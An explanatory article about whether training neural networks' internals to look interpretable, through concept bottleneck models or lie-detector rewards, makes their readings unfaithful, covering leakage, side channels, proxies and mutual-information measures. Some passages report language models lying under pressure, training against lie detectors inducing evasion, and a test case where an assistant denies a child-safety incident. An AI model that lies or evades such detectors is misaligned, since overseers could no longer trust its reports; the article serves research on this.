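# Does Training a Model's Internals to Look Interpretable Make Them Less Honest?

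## What does it mean to train a model's internals to look interpretable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. The finished network may sort bird photographs or write essays very well, but the numbers it computes along the way come with no labels saying what they represent. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean.

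Most interpretability researchers study a network after it has been trained. Some change the training itself, so that the model's internal numbers line up with concepts people already use, or so that a detector applied to those numbers gives a good result. They hope this will make the model's internals trustworthy, but it may only make them pass inspection.

### Activations, losses and gradients

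A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new vector to the next layer. In a bird classifier, the first vector holds pixel values and the last holds one score per species. The numbers in between are the activations, or internals. Each layer's vector is also a representation of the input, because later layers compute from it instead of from the photograph.

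Dell (2024), in *Deep Learning for Economists*, describes each layer's representation as slightly more abstract than the one before, and illustrates why the intermediate steps help. A classifier that scores "horse" directly from the pixels has only one weight per pixel for that class, and these weights form a single template. Because horses face left in some photographs and right in others, the template can have two heads.

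Training needs a loss: a single number that grows as the network's predictions depart from the right answers. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these rates efficiently, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

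Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines deep learning essentially as this kind of training applied to networks with many layers.

A developer's intentions affect the weights only through the loss. If two settings of the weights give the same loss, the loss doesn't favour the one a person would find natural. A developer can add a term to the loss for any number the network computes, such as an activation halfway through, and not just for the final answer.

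### Reading a score off the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from activations. The simplest version is linear, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a tool for studying what individual layers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general form:

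$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The vector $h$ holds the activations. A researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the total, $Wh + b$, into a prediction. Suppose a layer has three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the fitted weights for "deceptive" are $(1, 0.5, -2)$ with $b = 0.2$. The total is $2 - 0.5 - 1 + 0.2 = 0.7$, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.67. Fitting the probe does not change the network's own weights.

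An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that this result is weaker than it seems. The probe may rely on another feature that correlates with the property. A very flexible probe can fit noise, so careful researchers also train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. Later layers may also never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing.

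To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to interfere with it. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction $w$ from the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the model then does much worse at its task, the removed information was contributing. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

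### Two kinds of pressure

Concept supervision gives particular internal units a target. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer so that it has one unit per named concept, and add a loss that pulls each unit towards the human label for its concept. In their bird experiments there are 112 such concepts, covering things like wing colour and beak shape, and the later layers predict the species from those units. The training loss is then a weighted sum,

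$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch with the human labels costs. The value of a trained unit is a concept score: it is supposed to express how likely the named concept is to be present in the input.

In detector pressure, a developer fits a detector to a model's activations and then rewards or penalises the model according to the detector's output, without setting a target for any individual unit. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, for example, Cundy and Gleave (2025) let such a lie detector influence the labels a language model learned from.

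Part of the motive for training a model's internals is that good answers alone cannot show that the model is honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study training in which an evaluator scores a model's answers. They prove that if the evaluator would err on some cases outside the training set, training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, even when all the feedback during training is correct. A model that gives its own best answer and a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict behave identically until the evaluator makes a mistake. Feedback based on the model's internals might distinguish the two, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it as future work.

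The two pressures take their standards from different sources. Human concept labels stay fixed while the network changes, but a detector is built from some network's activations, so training that rearranges those activations can leave the detector measuring a direction that no longer means what it did.

### Honest in which sense?

People who ask whether training makes internals "more honest" may have either of two things in mind.

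A reading of a model's internals is faithful if it matches the information the model holds and uses. Barez and colleagues distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect the actual computation, from plausible ones, which merely seem reasonable to humans. Training internals to *look* interpretable almost guarantees plausible readings, but further evidence is needed to show that those readings are faithful.

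The other is a property of the model, which is honest if it does not state what it represents as false. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the model's own picture of the world, so a badly informed model can be honest and wrong. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and honesty separately. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and count a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but if anything less honest (−0.60), which shows that greater accuracy does not always come with greater honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so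 the results are limited evidence about current systems.

Ren and colleagues infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. Inferring them from its internals first requires a faithful reading of those internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true.

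Still, either kind of honesty can exist without the other. In one test conversation that Cundy and Gleave use, an app's assistant is given a log entry about a faulty filter that let unsuitable material reach children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. Suppose a model gives that reply while a probe on its activations reads "there was an incident". If the model uses that information to word its denial, the probe's reading is faithful even though the model is dishonest.

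For the reverse, take an example from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, by way of concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and none of the biopsy concepts covers that. Training can therefore fold information about metastases into the "grade" score. The recommendation may be perfectly sound, and the model has stated nothing that it represents as false. But a clinician who takes the score to be the grade misreads it, and a clinician who corrects the score changes the recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with grade. (Honesty comes cheap here, admittedly, since a classifier asserts very little.)

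### How a "black wings" unit can go wrong

A bird classifier might have a unit labelled "black wings". Training pushes the unit towards 1 when a photograph's label for black wings is yes and towards 0 when it is no. Even if the training works, and the unit is above 0.5 exactly when it should be, its value can still mislead in three ways.

**Leakage** is extra information inside the labelled unit. For example, the unit might output 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both count as "yes", so the unit's accuracy is perfect, but later layers can use the difference to distinguish the two birds. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates task leakage, where a concept's representation carries information about the final answer that the concept does not account for, from inter-concept leakage, where the extra information is about other concepts. The crow and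 blackbird example is task leakage. If the unit's output were slightly higher for birds with hooked beaks, that would be inter-concept leakage.

A **side channel** is a route from input to answer that bypasses the labelled concepts. The "black wings" unit could contain no surplus information and still barely affect the answer, because fifty unlabelled units next to it carry everything the classifier needs. Koh and colleagues point out that side channels affect interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value to see how the answer changes. The person can switch "black wings" to "no", but information about the wings still reaches the answer through the unlabelled units. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* also counts such bypasses as a form of leakage. Separate names for side channels and leakage within a unit are useful because inspecting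 the labelled unit can reveal surplus information in it but not a route around it.

**A proxy** is something that satisfies the label but only correlates with the concept. The bird data make proxies easy to learn. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species: if more than half the crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. A unit that recognises crows by their beaks and ignores wing colour would fit these labels perfectly. It would output "black wings" even for a crow with white wings, and the cleaned labels would count this as correct. The models in these experiments got only about 3 per cent of concepts wrong on average, but a species detector could achieve that error rate as easily as a wing detector.

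Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about answers. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that gets the best possible score from that evaluator in all circumstances reproduces the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes. The majority vote is one such learnable mistake. Detectors can have the same problem. Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector relied partly on a reply's syntax rather than on whether the reply was a lie.

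### Mutual information

To say how much extra information a unit carries, researchers need a unit of information and a way to count it. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

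If you toss two fair coins separately, you learn nothing about the first by looking at the second, so they share 0 bits of information. If you instead set the second coin to match the first every time, you can work out the first from the second, and they share 1 bit. If you set the second coin wrongly at random one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first remain after you look at the second, so they share about 0.53 bits.

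The same arithmetic applies to the birds. Suppose the photographs show crows, blackbirds, swans and egrets in equal numbers, so that the species carries 2 bits of uncertainty. The true answer to "black wings?" splits the four species into two pairs and removes 1 bit. The leaky unit, at 0.91 for crows, 0.97 for blackbirds and 0.04 for both white birds, identifies the species half the time and narrows it to two otherwise, which removes 1.5 bits. The extra half bit is the leakage, and no test of whether the unit is high for black wings and low for white ones would detect it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes concept-task leakage in the same way, as what the predicted concept reveals about the label minus what the true concept would reveal.

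This subtraction detects leakage but misses the other two failures. A unit that responds to the beaks of crows and blackbirds, and always outputs 1 for those two species and 0 for the rest, shares exactly 1 bit with the species, the same as the true concept. A clean unit that the classifier ignores also shares exactly 1 bit. *Measuring What Matters* reports a real case of ignored concepts from a comparison of four concept-based architectures, with one training run each. The architecture with by far the lowest leakage, 0.0017 on a scale where zero means none, scored that low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

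## How does hidden information get into concept scores?

The extra half bit in the "black wings" unit came from the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.97. No one labelled that difference or deliberately put information in it. Whether such a difference appears, and whether the classifier uses it, depends on how developers train the two halves of the model and on what passes between them.

### Encoder, head and three ways to train them

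A concept bottleneck model consists of an encoder $g$, which turns the input $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label head $f$, which predicts the answer from those scores alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Each training example comes with human concept labels $c$ and a correct answer $y$, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the model on them.

In independent training, the encoder and the head never meet until both are finished:

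$$g^* = \arg\min_g \sum L_c(g(x), c), \qquad f^* = \arg\min_f \sum L_y(f(c), y)$$

Here $L_c$ is the concept loss, $L_y$ is the task loss, and "arg min" gives the weights that minimize the sum over the training examples. The head learns from the true concepts but uses the encoder's scores once the model is in use.

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the scores this encoder really produces:

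$$f^* = \arg\min_f \sum L_y(f(g^*(x)), y)$$

Joint training fits both at once, on the weighted sum described earlier:

$$f^*, g^* = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \left[ \lambda L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) \right]$$

Only joint training lets the task loss change the encoder. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect, and the result is an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of test images, the joint model 19.9 per cent, and a network trained without concept labels 17.5 per cent. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training lets a model refine its version of the concepts to predict better. Much of the later research is about what this refinement involves.

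Developers also choose what the head receives. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard model as one whose head accepts only binary concepts at test time, so a score of 0.97 becomes a 1 before it reaches the head. In a soft model, the head receives the 0.97. Some soft models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number that the logistic function converts into a probability. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. The joint bird model used logits. When Koh and colleagues connected its head to probabilities instead, the error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, and they suspected that the conversion made optimisation harder. Another possible reason is that a probability leaves less usable room for surplus information than a logit does.

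### A leak that lowers the loss

Suppose every photograph in a bird dataset has a coin in one corner. The only labelled concept is "black wings", and the task is to predict whether the coin shows heads. The coin is fair and has nothing to do with the wings, but the encoder can detect it.

Both losses are cross-entropies, calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They are measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A clean encoder outputs exactly 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise, so its concept loss is 0. Its output contains no information about the coin, so the head's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each outcome, which gives a task loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

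Now compare an encoder that outputs these scores:

| | Heads ($y=1$) | Tails ($y=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| No black wings | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With a threshold at 0.5, every concept prediction is still correct, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The concept loss is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.010$ for heads and $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.030$ for tails, averaging about 0.020. But a task head that predicts "heads" whenever the score is within 0.02 of 0 or 1 is always right, so the task loss can fall from 0.693 to 0.

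The joint loss is therefore 0.693 for the clean model and about $0.020\lambda$ for the leaky one. Leaking gives the lower loss whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{0.693}{0.02025} \approx 34$$

For comparison, Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for their x-ray models and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds.

Setting $\lambda$ to 50 would not make the clean encoder the best one, because an encoder can send the same message with scores of 0.999 and 0.997. Their average concept loss is about 0.002, which raises the limit roughly tenfold, to about 346. Adding another 9 after the decimal point in both scores raises it tenfold again, so in this idealised setting no finite $\lambda$ is large enough.

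In practice the head has to distinguish the two values, which gets harder on the probability scale as the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002. On the logit scale the gap hardly changes, going from 1.12 (between 0.99 and 0.97) to 1.10 (between 0.999 and 0.997). This fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage less in models that pass on logits than in models that pass on probabilities. Leakage did not fall to zero in either.

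If anything, the comparison favors the clean encoder, because real encoders don't output exactly 1. Suppose a clean encoder outputs 0.98 and 0.02, for a concept loss of 0.0202. Splitting the 0.98 into 0.99 and 0.97, and the 0.02 into 0.01 and 0.03, adds only about 0.00005 nats to that loss. $\lambda$ would have to exceed 13,000 for this increase to outweigh the gain on the task.

The coin example needs a non-linear head because "heads" lies at both ends of the scale, but with two concepts a linear head is enough. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the encoder scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the head can tell the two animals apart by subtracting one score from the other. The concepts become slightly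 less likely under the model, but the label becomes much more likely, so the total loss falls.

### One-concept bottlenecks on knee x-rays

The first clear evidence came from joint models. Koh and colleagues had graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs as concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reduced the bottleneck to one sign at a time and compared the result with an "oracle", a predictor given the true value of the same sign.

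The oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the sign. A jointly trained model with one score should not do much better, since it has to estimate a value that the oracle is given. But its error was between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten signs the error was 0.42, so predictions from a single score, supposedly about one clinical sign, were almost as accurate as predictions from ten.

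Margeloiu and colleagues blamed the task loss. Independent and sequential encoders have no incentive to learn about the target, and they performed about as well as the oracle. That made task-blind training, in which the encoder never receives any signal from the task, look like the cure. In hindsight the same results contain a warning: the sequential model beat the oracle on nine of the ten signs, by 0.02 to 0.09 grades. (Some of this may be innocent, because a decimal estimate of a graded sign can be more informative than the recorded grade.)

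### Leakage when the encoder never sees the task

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested task-blind training with concepts that could not help with the task. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images and balanced the odd digits against the even ones. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their true values carried no information, and a head given only those values would be right half the time.

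The encoder was first trained on the concepts alone, then frozen. A head trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69 per cent.

A classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible images, and the probability it gives as a score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. All these images are on the "no" side, but their distances from the boundary vary with what they look like. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component of the images, which is the direction along which they vary most. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with this component, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. A classifier given only this component gets odd-or-even right 86 per cent of the time. The scores therefore contained some of the component's useful information, and the head, which was trained on the odd-or-even labels, learned to use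 it.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that soft scores unavoidably encode how the data are distributed, however the model is trained. How much they encode depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of their artificial tasks, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 per cent accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9 per cent when the encoder's last layer was linear, but 89.5 per cent when a logistic function limited its outputs to between 0 and 1. A concept model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task. For example, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves predict it poorly.

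*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) supports this with different artificial data, again designed so that the concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 0.5 with hard ones, as expected from uninformative concepts.

Rounding the scores removes whatever information is in the decimals, but it doesn't guarantee that the head uses meaningful concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also invented concepts by dividing the space of digit images with random planes and labelling each image by the side it fell on. A head given the hard values identified even digits with 56 per cent accuracy using one such concept and 78 per cent using a hundred. Soft scores for the same hundred concepts gave 92 per cent. The rise from 56 to 78 per cent is not leakage as defined here, because the information is in the true labels, but it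 shows that enough yes-or-no labels can describe an image well even when the concepts are meaningless.

Some recent models make the names of the concepts irrelevant altogether. They compute the scores as a linear function of an image's activations $h$, and the answer as a linear function of the scores. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\, h = W h$$

With enough concepts, the model is just a linear classifier on $h$, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained such models to recognise 100 kinds of object, using random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent. When they added a non-linear step to the encoder, swapping relevant concepts for irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. That is a real improvement,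 because accuracy then depends more on the choice of concepts. But accuracy was still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so plenty of information still passes through the irrelevant concepts.

### Spare units and decorrelated concepts

If concept scores carry extra information because the model has nowhere else to put it, giving the model a separate place for that information might help. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a problem with three independent hidden quantities. Each concept records whether one quantity is positive, and the label is "yes" if at least two of the three are positive.

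They first trained a joint model with only two of the three concepts. The true values of two concepts settle the label when they agree and leave a coin toss when they differ, which limits accuracy to 75 per cent. The model exceeded 90 per cent. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information.)

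Then they added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping that it would absorb the missing concept and leave the labelled scores clean. It did so unreliably, with an AUC for the missing concept of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. The two labelled scores still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69, so the extra unit reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. This makes sense, since nothing in the loss rewards a model for keeping information in the unlabelled unit once the labelled ones can carry it too. Even in a model with all three concepts, units predicted concepts they were not supposed to represent, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

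Concept whitening rotates a layer so that chosen dimensions line up with named concepts, and removes correlations between dimensions. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, aligning one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2". They picked a run that passed all the standard purity checks. Even so, a separate small network could predict each of "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from any single dimension with over 95 per cent accuracy.

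They give two reasons why the purity checks miss hidden information. First, a "dimension" in an image network is a whole grid of activations, and the checks reduce the grid to one summary number while later layers can use all of it. Second, two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the number determines the square. The mixing also made the model's explanation of itself unreliable. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally to whether a digit is less than 4, but the final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

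### What the surplus information is for

Hard models cannot pass hidden information through the decimals of their concept scores, and they usually predict less well than soft models. Havasi and colleagues reasoned that leakage gives soft models whatever hard models are missing, so they asked what that was. They identified two causes.

One is an insufficient concept set. A bottleneck assumes that once you know the concepts, the input has nothing more to tell you about the label:

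$$I(y; x \mid c) = 0$$

The coin in the corner and the metastases that no biopsy concept covers both break this assumption. Joint training can then improve predictions by encoding the missing information in the existing concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* finds that bird classifiers that limit this kind of leakage lose more accuracy as concepts are removed, and argues for tolerating some leakage on that basis. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) also links incomplete concept sets to leakage, and to cases where correcting some concept scores makes the answer worse.

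The other cause is an inexpressive concept predictor. Most encoders score each concept separately, so they cannot express that two concepts exclude each other. For example, an encoder might give fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each for a blurry photograph of an animal that has one or the other. A hard model that samples a separate yes-or-no answer for each concept will get "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter, which are both impossible for this animal. A soft head can learn that 0.5 and 0.5 together mean "one or the other". This is fairly innocent, but the head is then using the way this encoder assigns scores as well as the concepts themselves.

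To isolate this second cause, Havasi and colleagues used two datasets whose concepts are sufficient for the label. On the birds, they counted a concept prediction as correct only if all 112 concepts were right at once:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
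| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |

The two middle rows are the closest real-data match to the coin example. Concept accuracy is practically the same, but the model with the weaker concept loss identifies 7 per cent more of the birds. A better-fitted head could explain some of that gain, but Havasi and colleagues attribute it to leakage. Their interventions support this explanation, because replacing predicted concepts with true ones should have helped but made the jointly trained models worse. In the last row, the concept loss is too weak to keep the scores on the right side of 0.5, so an ordinary accuracy check would catch the problem. Concept accuracy is a strict measure here, since even the average error of 3 per cent per concept that Koh and colleagues reported means three or four mistakes per bird. Havasi and colleagues also propose a repair for each cause.

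Parisini and colleagues add that the head itself can cause hidden information to enter the concept scores. If the label depends on the concepts in a way that a linear head cannot compute, joint training tends to move the missing computation into the scores.

### A concept score that turns into the label

Leakage can appear even in a very simple task with a complete set of concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained models on artificial inputs with two binary concepts, where the label is "yes" if either concept is present:

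$$y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$$

Each input is a list of numbers computed from hidden variables, and a concept is present when its hidden variable is positive. A plot shows the distribution of scores for concept 1 from one hard model and two soft joint models, one trained at $\lambda = 1$ and the other at $\lambda = 0.01$.

In the hard model, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, as the true concept's values would, with a smaller peak around 0.5 for inputs the encoder can't clearly classify. The score contains information about concept 1 and little else.

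At $\lambda = 1$, the scores still fall on the correct side of 0.5 about as often as in the hard model. But inputs with the same value of concept 1 now get different scores depending on concept 2 and on the label, a difference that thresholded accuracy doesn't measure.

At $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution resembles the label's more than concept 1's. A score that followed the label completely would be high for an input that has concept 2 but not concept 1, and someone reading the score would wrongly conclude that concept 1 was present.

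Information about one concept can leak into another's score even when $c_1$ and $c_2$ together determine the answer, because the encoder has to estimate both and its estimates are sometimes uncertain. If the score for concept 1 also contains a hint about concept 2, the head can use that hint when the score for concept 2 is poor. Parisini and colleagues suggest that leakage between concepts may correct errors in this way. An intervention removes the hint along with the error. In their test, the hard model's accuracy rose steadily as they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, and the leakier models did worse.

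### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Ordinary gradient descent is enough to produce everything described here. The model doesn't have to be trying to get anything past its overseers, although words like "smuggle" and "hide" suggest that it is.

At the start of joint training, the scores for birds with black wings differ slightly between photographs, and by chance some of this variation correlates with the label. Using that correlation lowers the task loss, so gradient descent increases the weight the head gives it. The task loss then depends on the variation, so its gradient, passing back through the head, changes the encoder to make the scores differ more between labels. The concept loss opposes this only weakly, because a score of 0.97 for a concept that is present adds only 0.03 nats to the loss. Over thousands of small steps, the encoder and the head come to share a code that nobody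 designed.

The loss has one term for matching the concept labels and another for getting the answer right. It has no term for surplus information, so a model that leaks is doing what the loss rewards. Nothing in the process represents a human reader or what that reader will take "black wings" to mean. The digit experiment shows this even more clearly. Its encoder finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it could not have been concealing the answer to that task.

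## How is leakage measured, and how much of it is there?

Parisini and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids. The models differed only in $\lambda$, the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both models got every concept and every answer right on the test images. Parisini and colleagues then replaced each predicted concept with its true value, which should have changed nothing, since the predictions were already correct. The model with $\lambda = 0.1$ still got every answer right, but the accuracy of the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell by 67 percentage points.

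To detect a difference like this without intervening, researchers compare the information in a concept score with the information in the true concept. Neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy can detect it.

### Two scores built on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept $i$ as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\left[\, I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i) \,\right]_+}{H(y)}$$

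where $\hat{c}_i$ is the concept score, $c_i$ the true concept and $y$ the label. Dividing by the label's entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1. The subscript + means that a negative difference, a sign that the model has learned the concept badly, counts as 0. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

In the coin example, the label is a fair coin, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true concept, wing colour, carries 0 bits about the coin, but the score carries 1 bit because 0.99 and 0.01 always mean heads while 0.97 and 0.03 always mean tails. The CTL is therefore $(1-0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. For the "black wings" unit that separates crows from blackbirds, the CTL is $(1.5-1)/2 = 0.25$.

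CTL is an average over concepts, so it can make a serious leak look tiny. If one concept's score in a 112-concept model reveals the whole label and the other 111 leak nothing, CTL is only about 0.009. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking each concept's leakage separately, partly because this indicates which concepts are risky to intervene on.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It measures the overlap between two quantities $a$ and $b$ as the information they share, scaled by their entropies:

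$$R(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\, H(b)}}$$

The ICL of two concepts is the overlap between their scores minus the overlap between their true values:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \left[\, R(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - R(c_i, c_j) \,\right]_+$$

True concepts often go together (most birds with black wings have black tails), so the formula subtracts the overlap that the concepts really have.

Other papers use the same name for different quantities. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, subtract the two mutual informations first and then divide by the entropies of the predicted scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* compares one concept's representation with the *true* value of another concept, rather than with its predicted score. Three small cases show how far apart the definitions can be. Each concept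 is present half the time, and each "extra" is one bit:

| Concepts and scores | Parisini | Moreau | *In Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts; score 1 also reveals concept 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 bit |
| Unrelated concepts; both scores also reveal the same coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Concepts that always occur together; both scores also reveal the same coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the true concepts already overlap completely, so Parisini and colleagues' normalised difference cannot rise. An ICL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

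### Conditioning on the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $c$ and $\hat{c}$ are the full lists of concepts and scores. This sounds like the same idea as CTL, but the two can disagree completely:

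| What the score reveals | CTL of that score | $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A coin-flip label unrelated to its concept | 1 | 1 bit |
| The label itself, where the label is "concept 1 or concept 2" | 0.62 | 0 |
| Body size instead of wing colour, where the label is one of four species | 0 | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the true concepts fully determine the label, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 0 and no score can add information about the label. The conditional measure is therefore zero on every task with a complete set of concepts, even when the score for concept 1 has become a copy of the label. It suits tasks where the concepts don't fully determine the label.

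In the last row, the unit labelled "black wings" outputs 1 for crows and swans and 0 for blackbirds and egrets. It carries 1 bit about the species, the same amount as true wing colour, so the subtraction gives a CTL of 0. The conditional measure detects that this is a different bit. Concept accuracy would also reveal a case this crude, since the unit is right only half the time. But a score can also lose a little information about its own concept and gain a little about something else, and CTL then measures only the net change.

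CTL also examines one score at a time. If cats and dogs differ only in whether "fur" scores slightly above "tail", each score alone may reveal almost nothing about the animal. The conditional measure would include that information because it considers all the scores together, but it gives one total for the whole bottleneck, so it doesn't identify which concept is responsible. None of these measures shows whether the label head uses the information in the scores.

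### Estimating information from samples

The examples so far use scores that take only a few exact values. Real scores are continuous, and researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of test examples.

Moreau and colleagues smooth the scores by replacing each data point with a bell curve of width

$$\sigma = 1.06 \cdot \text{std} \cdot N^{-1/5}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the score and $N$ the number of examples. In the coin example the standard deviation is about 0.48, so with 1,000 images the width is about 0.13. The gap between heads and tails is 0.02. Smoothing blurs the two together, and the estimate comes out at about 0.009 bits when the true value is 1 bit. Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points, which adapts better to fine detail. Leakage in real models is probably seldom as compact as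 the coin code, but the choice of estimator can clearly decide whether a leak appears at all.

ICL has a further problem because it divides by the entropy of the scores. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its scale and can be negative, so in principle converting probabilities to logits changes the ICL without changing the information in the scores. CTL avoids this problem because it divides by the entropy of the label, which is categorical.

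Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts plus the scores, and taking the difference between their average log losses. On average, a classifier's log loss is at least as high as the true entropy, so the estimate is too low if the classifier that sees the scores is weak and too high if the other one is.

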